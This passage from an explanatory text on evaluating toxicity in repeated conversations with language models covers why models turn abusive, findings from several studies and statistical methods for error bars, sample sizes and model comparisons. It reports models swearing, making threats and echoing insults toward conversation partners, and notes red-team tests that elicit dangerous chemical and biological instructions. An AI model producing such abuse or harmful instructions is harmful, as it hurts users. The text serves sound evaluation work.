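The numbered replies may stem from the wording of the partner's instructions. Takács told the partner, Mistral-7B, to "generate messages" that were toxic, and it may sometimes have responded with a list of sample insults, as if asked for examples. Assistant models often answer a numbered list point by point, so a single list could explain a burst of quotations. Restarting the conversation just before and just after a list would test this.

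It would also help to measure how much each toxic reply copied from the model's own earlier replies. If the reply in round seven reuses the numbered list from round six, the model is following its own pattern, but if it quotes new insults from the partner's latest message, the partner is supplying new material.

Takács suggests that models have an effective filter against writing new insults and a weaker one for handling insults they receive. This is speculation, because the experiment didn't examine the inside of any model. A simpler possible explanation is that the models were trained to be helpful, and a detailed response to a message often quotes it.

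### Toxicity passing between partners

Larger collections of conversations confirm that toxic messages and toxic replies tend to occur together, but they are less useful for showing that one causes the other.

Yan and colleagues collected publicly shared chatbot conversations and, for each one, averaged the toxicity scores of the user's messages and the model's replies separately. On all five platforms, models tended to be more toxic in conversations where users were more toxic. The correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.66 with Detoxify and were similar with OpenAI's tool. They conclude that toxic users elicit toxic replies.

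That is plausible, but a shared topic would have the same effect. If someone pastes in an abusive email and asks for a summary, both sides may score high for toxicity without either being hostile. Averages over whole conversations also don't show which side became toxic first. Comparing each reply with the user's messages before and after it would help show which side influenced the other.

In Takács's experiment, the partner's hostility hardly varied, so something more specific, such as the wording or format of a message, must be why only some conversations turned toxic.

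Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara (2026), in *Harm in AI-Driven Societies*, studied Chirper.ai, a social network whose accounts are all language models. They analysed about 8 million English posts and comments, and counted an agent as exposed to each post it commented on. Most toxic comments were replies to toxic posts, though a substantial share were replies to harmless ones. Nearly all the content came from models with at least 34 billion parameters.

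The study reports that agents became more likely to have written a toxic comment as they were exposed to more posts, even harmless ones. This probability is cumulative, so it would rise even if exposure had no effect. If each comment has a 3 per cent chance of being toxic, an agent has a 78 per cent chance of having written at least one toxic comment after fifty. The difference between toxic and harmless posts is more informative, since the probability was significantly higher for agents exposed to the same number of toxic posts. However, agents chose which posts to answer, and those with aggressive personalities may have sought out arguments.

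Coppolillo and colleagues also distinguish induced from spontaneous toxicity using two measures for each agent:

induced rate = (toxic comments on toxic posts) / (toxic posts answered)

spontaneous share = (toxic comments on harmless posts) / (all toxic comments)

The induced rate and the spontaneous share had a correlation of −0.814, which the researchers take as evidence that some agents mainly react to toxicity while others produce it unprompted. Part of this correlation results from how the two measures are calculated. Each additional toxic comment on a toxic post raises the induced rate and, by increasing the total number of toxic comments, lowers the spontaneous share. An agent with toxic comments only on harmless posts has a spontaneous share of 1 and, if it has answered any toxic posts, an induced rate of 0.

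The researchers then used a language model to check the descriptions that people had written for the agents. About 68 per cent of the agents that produced toxic comments had no explicit instruction to do so, but this doesn't prove that exposure was the cause.

A study with a fixed set of hostile messages gives stronger evidence that a model can become abusive in response to an abusive partner. Tantucci and Culpeper (2026), in *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, used five real arguments over parking that bystanders or participants had filmed. They gave ChatGPT 4.0 each turn of an argument, with its context, and compared its replies with what the people had said. The model became more impolite as the arguments went on. According to Lancaster University's *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better*, it eventually swore and made threats, and in several instances was ruder than the people.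 It also often used sarcasm, which a classifier that looks for insulting words may miss.

*Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* measures impoliteness by adding up conventional insults, rude words, the use of "you" and the length of the reply, so a reply can score higher partly because it is longer. The scores aren't comparable with Detoxify's, although the swearing and threats would count as toxic on almost any definition.

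The result is limited evidence about assistants because of the instructions the model received. Desmarais (2026) reports in *ChatGPT mirrors abusive language in heated conversations, study finds* that the researchers asked for the most plausible response to the latest message. The most plausible response in a shouting match is often an insult, so the model may have been predicting how a person would react. The models in Takács's experiment, by contrast, had instructions to be helpful assistants.

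Later messages came after more abuse, but they were also often harsher, because the arguments tended to escalate. To separate these effects, an evaluator could give the model a late message without the earlier argument. If the reply is just as rude, the late message is enough to explain it, but if it is milder, the earlier argument contributed to the rudeness.

### How the causes combine

The course of the conversation is the best-supported explanation for why toxicity persisted in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-Nemo-12B. The chance calculation makes independent bad luck implausible for both models, and Qwen's 49 clean conversations are evidence against a broad weakness. Both models could still have a narrow weakness, which only restarts from the right point in the conversation could confirm.

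For Llama3.2-3B, there is little sign that one toxic reply led to another. A small, fairly steady tendency to quote insults would explain most of its results.

Several causes can also combine, as in the earlier example of the reworded message, and their chances then multiply. Suppose an extreme conversation requires the partner to send a list of insults (which happens in one run in twenty), the model to quote the list (one time in two) and the quoting to continue for most of the remaining rounds (four times in five). The chance of an extreme conversation is then

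0.05 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.02,

or one in fifty. Asking what percentage of the problem is due to each cause has no useful answer, because halving any one of the three numbers would halve the rate.

It is still worth measuring the numbers separately, because different remedies change different numbers. Training a model to paraphrase insults would reduce the chance that it quotes a list of them. Takács recommends ending a conversation automatically as soon as toxicity appears, which stops the toxicity from continuing. On the published figures, this would have cut Qwen's toxic replies from seven to one and Mistral-Nemo's from 27 to nine. Llama3.2-3B's would have fallen only from twelve to nine, and its users would have lost the rest of nine conversations that were mostly clean.

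## Error bars, sample sizes and reporting

Qwen2.5-7B's seven toxic replies all came from one conversation, so another fifty runs could easily produce none or twice as many. A published rate therefore needs an error bar to show how much it might change if someone repeated the test.

### Why the conversation is the unit that counts

The usual formulas for error bars assume independent observations. Separate conversations meet this assumption, but replies within a conversation don't, because earlier replies affect later ones. Fifty conversations of twelve replies each therefore give 50 independent observations, not 600.

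The other 550 replies still add some information, depending on how alike the replies in a conversation are. Survey statisticians use the design effect to work out how much:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r,

where m is the number of replies per conversation and r is the intraclass correlation. This is the dispersion ratio again, now used to discount the sample size. With twelve replies and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.3 = 4.3, so 600 replies carry as much information as 600/4.3, or about 140, independent ones. The true standard error is √4.3, or about 2.1, times what the usual formula gives.

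Making conversations longer hardly improves precision. Fifty conversations of 24 rounds produce 1,200 replies, but the design effect rises to 7.9, so the replies are equivalent to only about 150 independent ones. A hundred conversations of twelve rounds take the same computing time and are equivalent to about 280.

Miller gives a standard error that allows for such groups without a separate estimate of r. For conversations it can be written as

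clustered standard error = √( Σ (x − mp)² ) / N,

where x is the number of toxic replies in a conversation, p is the overall toxicity rate and N is the total number of replies. For Qwen2.5-7B, p is 7/600, so the expected number of toxic replies per conversation is 0.14. The extreme conversation exceeded this by 6.86, and the other 49 fell short by 0.14 each. The squares add up to 48, and √48/600 is 1.2 percentage points. The formula for independent replies gives 0.4 points, which is 2.6 times too small.

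Errors of this size also occur in ordinary benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller calculated a standard error of 1.34 points with clustering and 0.44 without, a threefold difference. On MGSM, which has ten versions of each of 250 mathematics problems, the clustered error was 1.9 times the unclustered one. That implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem, close to the 0.3 in the example above. On RACE-H, another reading test, the clustered error was only 10 per cent larger.

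Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, tested whether measurements of each turn, such as how far its meaning had moved from the previous turn, were related to labels for manipulative behaviour in 202 conversations between people and language models. When the test treated turns as independent, 65 relationships were significant. Only 35 remained significant after a correction that included resampling whole conversations. The proportion may not hold elsewhere, because the conversations came from four users and one of them contributed 79 per cent of the data. On three public collections of dialogue, the correction changed almost nothing. On a fourth, of counselling sessions, resampling whole sessions made the typical interval 1.7 times as wide.

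Schessl also checked 30 published papers for this mistake in a separate audit. Five did nothing to account for dependence between turns, including one that tested 15,345 pooled responses. The papers weren't a random sample, so the audit doesn't show how common the mistake is.

Evaluators can easily calculate an interval by resampling whole conversations, a form of the bootstrap. They draw fifty conversations at random from the original fifty, allowing repeats, calculate the toxicity rate, and do this several thousand times. The middle 95 per cent of these rates form the interval. However, the method works badly when toxicity is concentrated in one conversation. For the concentrated model described earlier, with twelve toxic replies in a single conversation, about 36 per cent of the resamples would leave that conversation out. The interval would run from 0 to 6 per cent, even though the rate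 cannot be 0 for a model that has already given toxic replies.

The clustered standard error has a similar weakness. In simulations, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that it gave intervals that were too narrow when there was little data. Of the methods they compared on grouped data, only one was accurate at every sample size. It was based on the beta-binomial model, which gives each group its own rate.

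When toxicity is rare, it is simpler and safer to record one yes or no per conversation, such as whether it was flagged. The fifty yes-or-no results are independent, so the evaluator can use well-tested methods for proportions. The clustered standard error is still useful for the share of toxic replies if those replies come from a reasonable number of conversations.

### Intervals for rare events

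A 95 per cent confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in 95 per cent of repeated experiments. The textbook version for a proportion p from n conversations is

p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n ).

The normal-approximation interval fails for rare events. If one of fifty conversations is flagged, the 95 per cent interval runs from −1.9 to 5.9 per cent. If none is flagged, the interval has zero width, even though fifty clean conversations don't prove that the model is never toxic. Bowyer and colleagues also found the interval too narrow on average. In their simulations with 100 observations, 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 per cent of the time.

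The Wilson interval corrects this by moving the centre away from 0 or 1 and widening the range. With z = 1.96, its limits are

( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ).

The upper limit of the exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, is the rate that would give a 2.5 per cent chance of a count at or below the observed one. The lower limit is the rate that would give the same chance of a count at or above it. The table applies all three methods to counts from Takács, assuming fifty conversations per model, and to a hypothetical model with no flagged conversations.

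| Flagged conversations | Share | Textbook interval | Wilson | Exact binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 50 (Llama3.2-3B, Mistral-Nemo-12B) | 18% | 7.4% to 28.6% | 9.8% to 30.8% | 8.6% to 31.4% |
| 4 of 50 (Mistral-7B) | 8% | 0.5% to 15.5% | 3.2% to 18.8% | 2.2% to 19.2% |
| 1 of 50 (Qwen2.5-7B) | 2% | −1.9% to 5.9% | 0.4% to 10.5% | 0.05% to 10.6% |
| 0 of 50 (hypothetical) | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7.1% | 0% to 7.1% |

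The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95 per cent of the time, but it is usually wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues therefore recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that initially treats all rates as equally likely. For Qwen2.5-7B, the Bayesian interval is 0.5 to 10.4 per cent, so the choice between the two makes little difference.

When no toxic output appears in n conversations, the rule of three gives a quick upper limit of 3/n for the rate. This approximates the rate r at which the chance of seeing no toxic output would be 5 per cent, so that (1 − r)^n = 0.05. For fifty conversations, the equation gives 5.8 per cent and the rule gives 6 per cent. The table has 7.1 per cent because its intervals allow a 2.5 per cent error at each end, while the rule of three puts the whole 5 per cent at the top.

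These limits weaken Takács's distinction between models that fail often and models that fail severely. Four of the six models had no extreme conversations, but the true rate for each could still be as high as 6 per cent, three times the 2 per cent observed for Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-Nemo-12B.

All of these intervals measure only random variation between repeated runs, not the scorer's mistakes or the effect of choosing a different opening message.

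### How many conversations to run

If a fraction r of conversations turns toxic, the number needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one is

n = log(0.05) / log(1 − r).

For an event with a 1 per cent rate, n is 299. The times below are based on twelve rounds, a language-model partner and three seconds per message, as in the earlier examples.

| True rate | Chance that 50 conversations include one | Conversations for a 95% chance | Computing time |
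|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.5% | 29 | 35 minutes |
| 5% | 92% | 59 | 1 hour 11 minutes |
| 2% | 64% | 149 | 3 hours |
| 1% | 39% | 299 | 6 hours |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2,995 | 60 hours |

Fifty conversations are enough to notice a common problem, but a rare one will often not appear in them. Three hundred is a reasonable target for a small model on one graphics card, because a test of that size can run overnight.

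Measuring how often an event happens takes many more conversations than seeing it once. If 3 of 300 conversations are extreme, the Wilson interval runs from 0.3 to 2.9 per cent. Estimating a rate of 1 per cent to within half a percentage point would take about 1,500 conversations.

The evaluator should fix the number of conversations before starting. Stopping at the first toxic conversation and dividing one by the total number of conversations exaggerates the rate on average, because an early toxic conversation produces a very high estimate. If the true rate is 2 per cent, the average estimate will be about 8 per cent. An evaluator who stops early should report the stopping rule with the result.

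### When to add scenarios instead

Under Miller's formula, a fixed number of conversations gives the most precise average when each one uses a different scenario. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a different measurement, a comparison of how models respond to prompts. It explicitly assumes that new prompts are available and require no resources beyond those used to generate the responses.

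A good scenario often does cost something, because someone has to write it, check that it is realistic and make sure that it differs from the others. Let C be the cost of preparing a scenario, measured in conversations. Minimising the variance for a given total cost gives the best number of runs per scenario:

K = √( C × S / V ),

where V is the variance between scenarios and S is the average variance between runs of one scenario, as before. In Miller's example, with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, S is twice V. If preparing a scenario costs as much as fifty conversations, the best K is √(50 × 2), or 10.

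More repeats are needed when toxicity is rare. Suppose scenarios have an average flagged rate of 5 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. V is then 0.0025 and S is 0.045, so S is 18 times V and the best K is 30. Chance differences between runs are much larger than the differences between scenarios, so a handful of runs per scenario would reveal little about which scenarios are dangerous.

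*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) recommends running a small pilot to find out where the variation comes from before using the rest of the budget. In a test with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, differences between questions accounted for about 80 per cent of the error variance. Asking every question three times gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as the error from dividing the same budget according to the pilot.

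The same paper's safety test covered 141 pairs of prompts and replies, and disagreement between three judge models was the largest source of error. Using three judges and three wordings of the judging prompt cut the standard error by 49 per cent but took nine times as many judgments. Adding two more wordings and eight repeats of everything cut it by only another 5 per cent and took 120 times the original number. The result shows that asking a judge again about the same reply is wasteful. It is not evidence against repeating conversations, because the test didn't measure how much a new conversation would differ.

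Messing also found that ordinary error bars, which ignored the choice of judge and wording, were 53 to 70 per cent too small. Adding more items doesn't fix this, because the interval shrinks around whatever result that particular judge produces and becomes more likely to miss the true value. The same would happen if an evaluator used 3,000 runs of a single scenario to describe how the model behaves in general.

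Wang points out that if an evaluator cares only about one specific set of questions, variation between runs is the only variation that counts. A company that uses a fixed system prompt to handle one kind of complaint may be in roughly this position and should spend most of its budget on repeated runs. Someone ranking models for general use needs many scenarios, because fifty runs of one scenario don't show how a model behaves in the others.

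### From a test to thousands of users

Multiplying both ends of the interval by the expected number of conversations gives a simple projection of how many will contain a toxic reply. For Qwen2.5-7B, whose interval is 0.4 to 10.5 per cent, 10,000 conversations like those in the test would include between 35 and 1,050 with a toxic reply. A model with no toxic replies in fifty runs could still produce about 600 such conversations. These figures apply only if real users are as consistently hostile as the test partner.

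In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to predict rare failures that never occurred in the test. They start from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to that query will show the unwanted behaviour. A query with a probability of one in a thousand can look harmless when an evaluator tries it once. Measuring this probability for every query in the test gives much more information than recording that the answers were clean.

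Most of the danger lies in the few riskiest queries, so the method uses three steps to estimate how the highest probability grows with the number of queries.

1. Convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p).
2. Take the ten queries with the highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of how rare such a score is.
3. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release, and convert the score back into a probability.

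On such a line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 0.1 per cent and the riskiest in 1,000 has 1 per cent. With natural logarithms, −log p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, so the factor is two thirds. Applying it again gives 3.07, so the riskiest query in 10,000 should have a probability of 4.6 per cent, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 13 per cent.

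Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their sizes and models, 72 per cent of the forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten. These forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

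A factor of ten in either direction is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1 per cent would count as accurate if the true figure were anywhere from 0.1 to 10 per cent. The forecast is also based on only ten queries, so an unusual test set can skew it, and it assumes that users' queries come from the same distribution as the test queries.

Nobody appears to have applied the method to toxicity in conversations. The equivalent of a query would be a saved conversation up to the partner's latest message, and an evaluator could estimate the chance of a toxic reply by restarting from that point many times. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues read the probability of one harmful sentence directly from the model, which takes a single calculation. Toxic replies can take too many forms for that, so an evaluator would have to sample them. This would take a lot of computation, because a context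 with a one-in-10,000 risk would need tens of thousands of restarts.

### Comparing models

Llama3.2-3B had nine flagged conversations out of fifty, and Qwen2.5-7B had one out of fifty. Fisher's exact test calculates how likely a split at least this uneven would be if both models had the same underlying rate. With ten flagged conversations among the 100, the chance that Llama3.2-3B would have nine or more of them is 0.8 per cent. Including equally uneven splits in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.016.

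On its own, this is fairly good evidence of a difference. Bowyer and colleagues consider Fisher's test too cautious with small samples and prefer a Bayesian comparison, which gives a 99.6 per cent probability that Llama3.2-3B has the higher rate. The size of the difference is much less certain. The estimate is 16 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of about 4 to 29 points, based on the two Wilson intervals.

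However, six models form 15 pairs, and this pair is tied with Mistral-Nemo-12B and Qwen2.5-7B for the largest gap. Multiplying the p-value by 15, the simplest correction for multiple comparisons, gives 0.23. A gap this large between the best and worst of six models would not be very surprising even if all six had the same rate. Neither pair would count as significant after this correction, and the other pairs have smaller gaps. The same caution applies to the 99.6 per cent, which also ignores how the pair was chosen.

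A single test of whether all six models have the same rate gives a p-value of about 0.04. The models may well differ, but there isn't enough data to tell which ones do. The ranking from 2 to 18 per cent is therefore a poor guide for choosing between them.

The claim that some models give "up to seven times more toxic responses per dialogue" is weaker still, because it is based on Qwen2.5-7B's only flagged conversation. One observation is too few to calculate an error bar. If Qwen2.5-7B had also given a single toxic reply in another conversation, its average per flagged conversation would have dropped from seven to four, and the ratio of that average to Llama3.2-3B's would have dropped from about five to three.

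A firmer comparison needs many more runs. For two independent groups of conversations, Miller's sample-size formula becomes

n per model = 7.85 × ( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ) / (p₁ − p₂)²,

which gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5 per cent level. Telling a flagged rate of 18 per cent from one of 8 per cent takes about 174 conversations per model. With fifty each, the chance of detecting it is at best about one in three. Telling 2 per cent from 1 per cent takes about 2,300 per model.

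Testing all models on the same scenarios reduces the number needed. Some scenarios provoke every model, and subtracting one model's flagged rate from the other's within each scenario removes that shared effect. If the two averages have standard errors A and B, and the models' results across scenarios have correlation ρ, the standard error of the difference is

√( A² + B² − 2ρAB ).

If two scores each have a standard error of 2 points, the standard error of their difference is 2.8 points when their correlation is zero, 2.0 when it is 0.5 and 1.3 when it is 0.8. Wang shows the effect on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions. With one answer per question and no pairing, two typical models had to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Either pairing the questions or averaging many answers to each reduced this to 8 points, and doing both reduced it to between 2 and 4.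 These tests measured correct answers, so the gain for toxicity could be larger or smaller.

Evaluators can pair two models' results by scenario, but not by individual run. Even if run 17 of each model uses the same seed, the same random numbers select different words from different models, so the two conversations have no more in common than any other two. A test with only one scenario therefore has no natural pairs, but an evaluator can create them by saving fifty partly finished conversations and asking both models for the next reply to each. This measures single replies rather than whole conversations.

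### How studies report their uncertainty

Some studies repeat their tests but publish only the average. Hu, Hee and colleagues (2025), in *Toxicity Red-Teaming*, tested models, including several small ones, in languages used in Singapore. In one task, each model replied to hateful statements and a judge decided whether each reply was also hateful. The researchers ran everything three times at a temperature of 0.1 and reported the mean. Mistral-7B gave hateful replies to an average of 9.74 per cent of the Malay prompts.

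Readers can't tell whether the three runs gave 9.7, 9.7 and 9.8 per cent or 5, 10 and 14. Even with the three separate figures, they could learn little about rare events, and Broadwater likewise concludes that three or fewer samples per prompt are too few to judge how reliably a model behaves. The paper does give the number of prompts, 1,581, so readers can calculate a rough interval of 8.4 to 11.3 per cent for the Malay result if the prompts count as independent.

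Hu and colleagues also use paired t-tests to mark rates that differ significantly from the same model's English rate. A paired test needs matched prompts, but there were 2,563 prompts in English and 1,581 in Malay, so readers need to know which ones the researchers matched. At least one mark looks like a mistake, because it labels Qwen2.5-7B's Chinese rate as significantly different from its English rate although both are 0.00 per cent.

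Fraser and colleagues drew bands from the lowest to the highest of five results. These are more informative than an average because they show how far individual runs can stray. But readers may mistake the bands for confidence intervals, and they don't cover all the likely results. A sixth run would have a one in three chance of falling outside the range of the first five. The band also tends to widen as researchers add runs, so a study with fifty runs would appear less consistent than one with five.

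Larsen reported a stability score for each model with 95 per cent intervals, calculated with the Wilson method for percentages and by resampling prompts for averages. Llama 3.1 8B changed its decision on 27.3 per cent of prompts (interval 24.4 to 30.3 per cent). Larsen's style of reporting is the most useful of the three because readers can see both how much the model varies and how precise the measurement is.

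The interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of prompts. When a different judge model labelled the same Llama replies, the figure rose to 32 per cent, outside the interval. Messing's point about judges applies here. Publishing both judges' results, as Larsen did, lets readers see the difference.

*The Tokens Strike Back* (2026), which tests a way to make a different type of language model safer, reports two kinds of uncertainty separately. It gives a confidence interval from resampling prompts 5,000 times, and a standard deviation across three seeds, described as "not a confidence interval". A study of repeated conversations could likewise resample scenarios to get a confidence interval and report the spread between runs of each scenario alongside it.

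### A model results paragraph

The paragraph below reports invented results for one small model. A real report would put it next to the table of settings.

In the hostile scenario, 12 of 300 conversations contained at least one toxic reply (4.0 per cent; 95 per cent Wilson interval 2.3 to 6.9), and 3 were extreme (1.0 per cent; 0.3 to 2.9). Of the model's 3,600 replies, 42 were toxic (1.2 per cent; standard error clustered by conversation, 0.5 points). Six of the flagged conversations had one toxic reply, two had two, and the others had five, eight, nine and ten. Two readers who did not know the scores found that the model was toxic in its own words in 7 conversations (2.3 per cent; 1.1 to 4.7), one of them extreme. In the other flagged conversations, it only quoted its partner. The same three conversations were extreme at thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. In the neutral scenario, none of 300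 conversations was flagged, so the true rate is below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The number of runs was fixed in advance. These intervals cover only repeated runs of the two scenarios with one classifier, and the model may behave differently in other scenarios.

Readers of any study of repeated conversations should ask for:

- the number of conversations behind every percentage, including averages "per toxic conversation";
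- a count of how many conversations had no toxic replies, one, two and so on;
- intervals that treat the conversation as the unit, with an upper limit even when the count is zero;
- a sentence on what the error bars leave out, such as other scenarios or another judge;
- for any ranking, the size of each difference with its interval, and the number of comparisons made;
- full transcripts of the extreme conversations.
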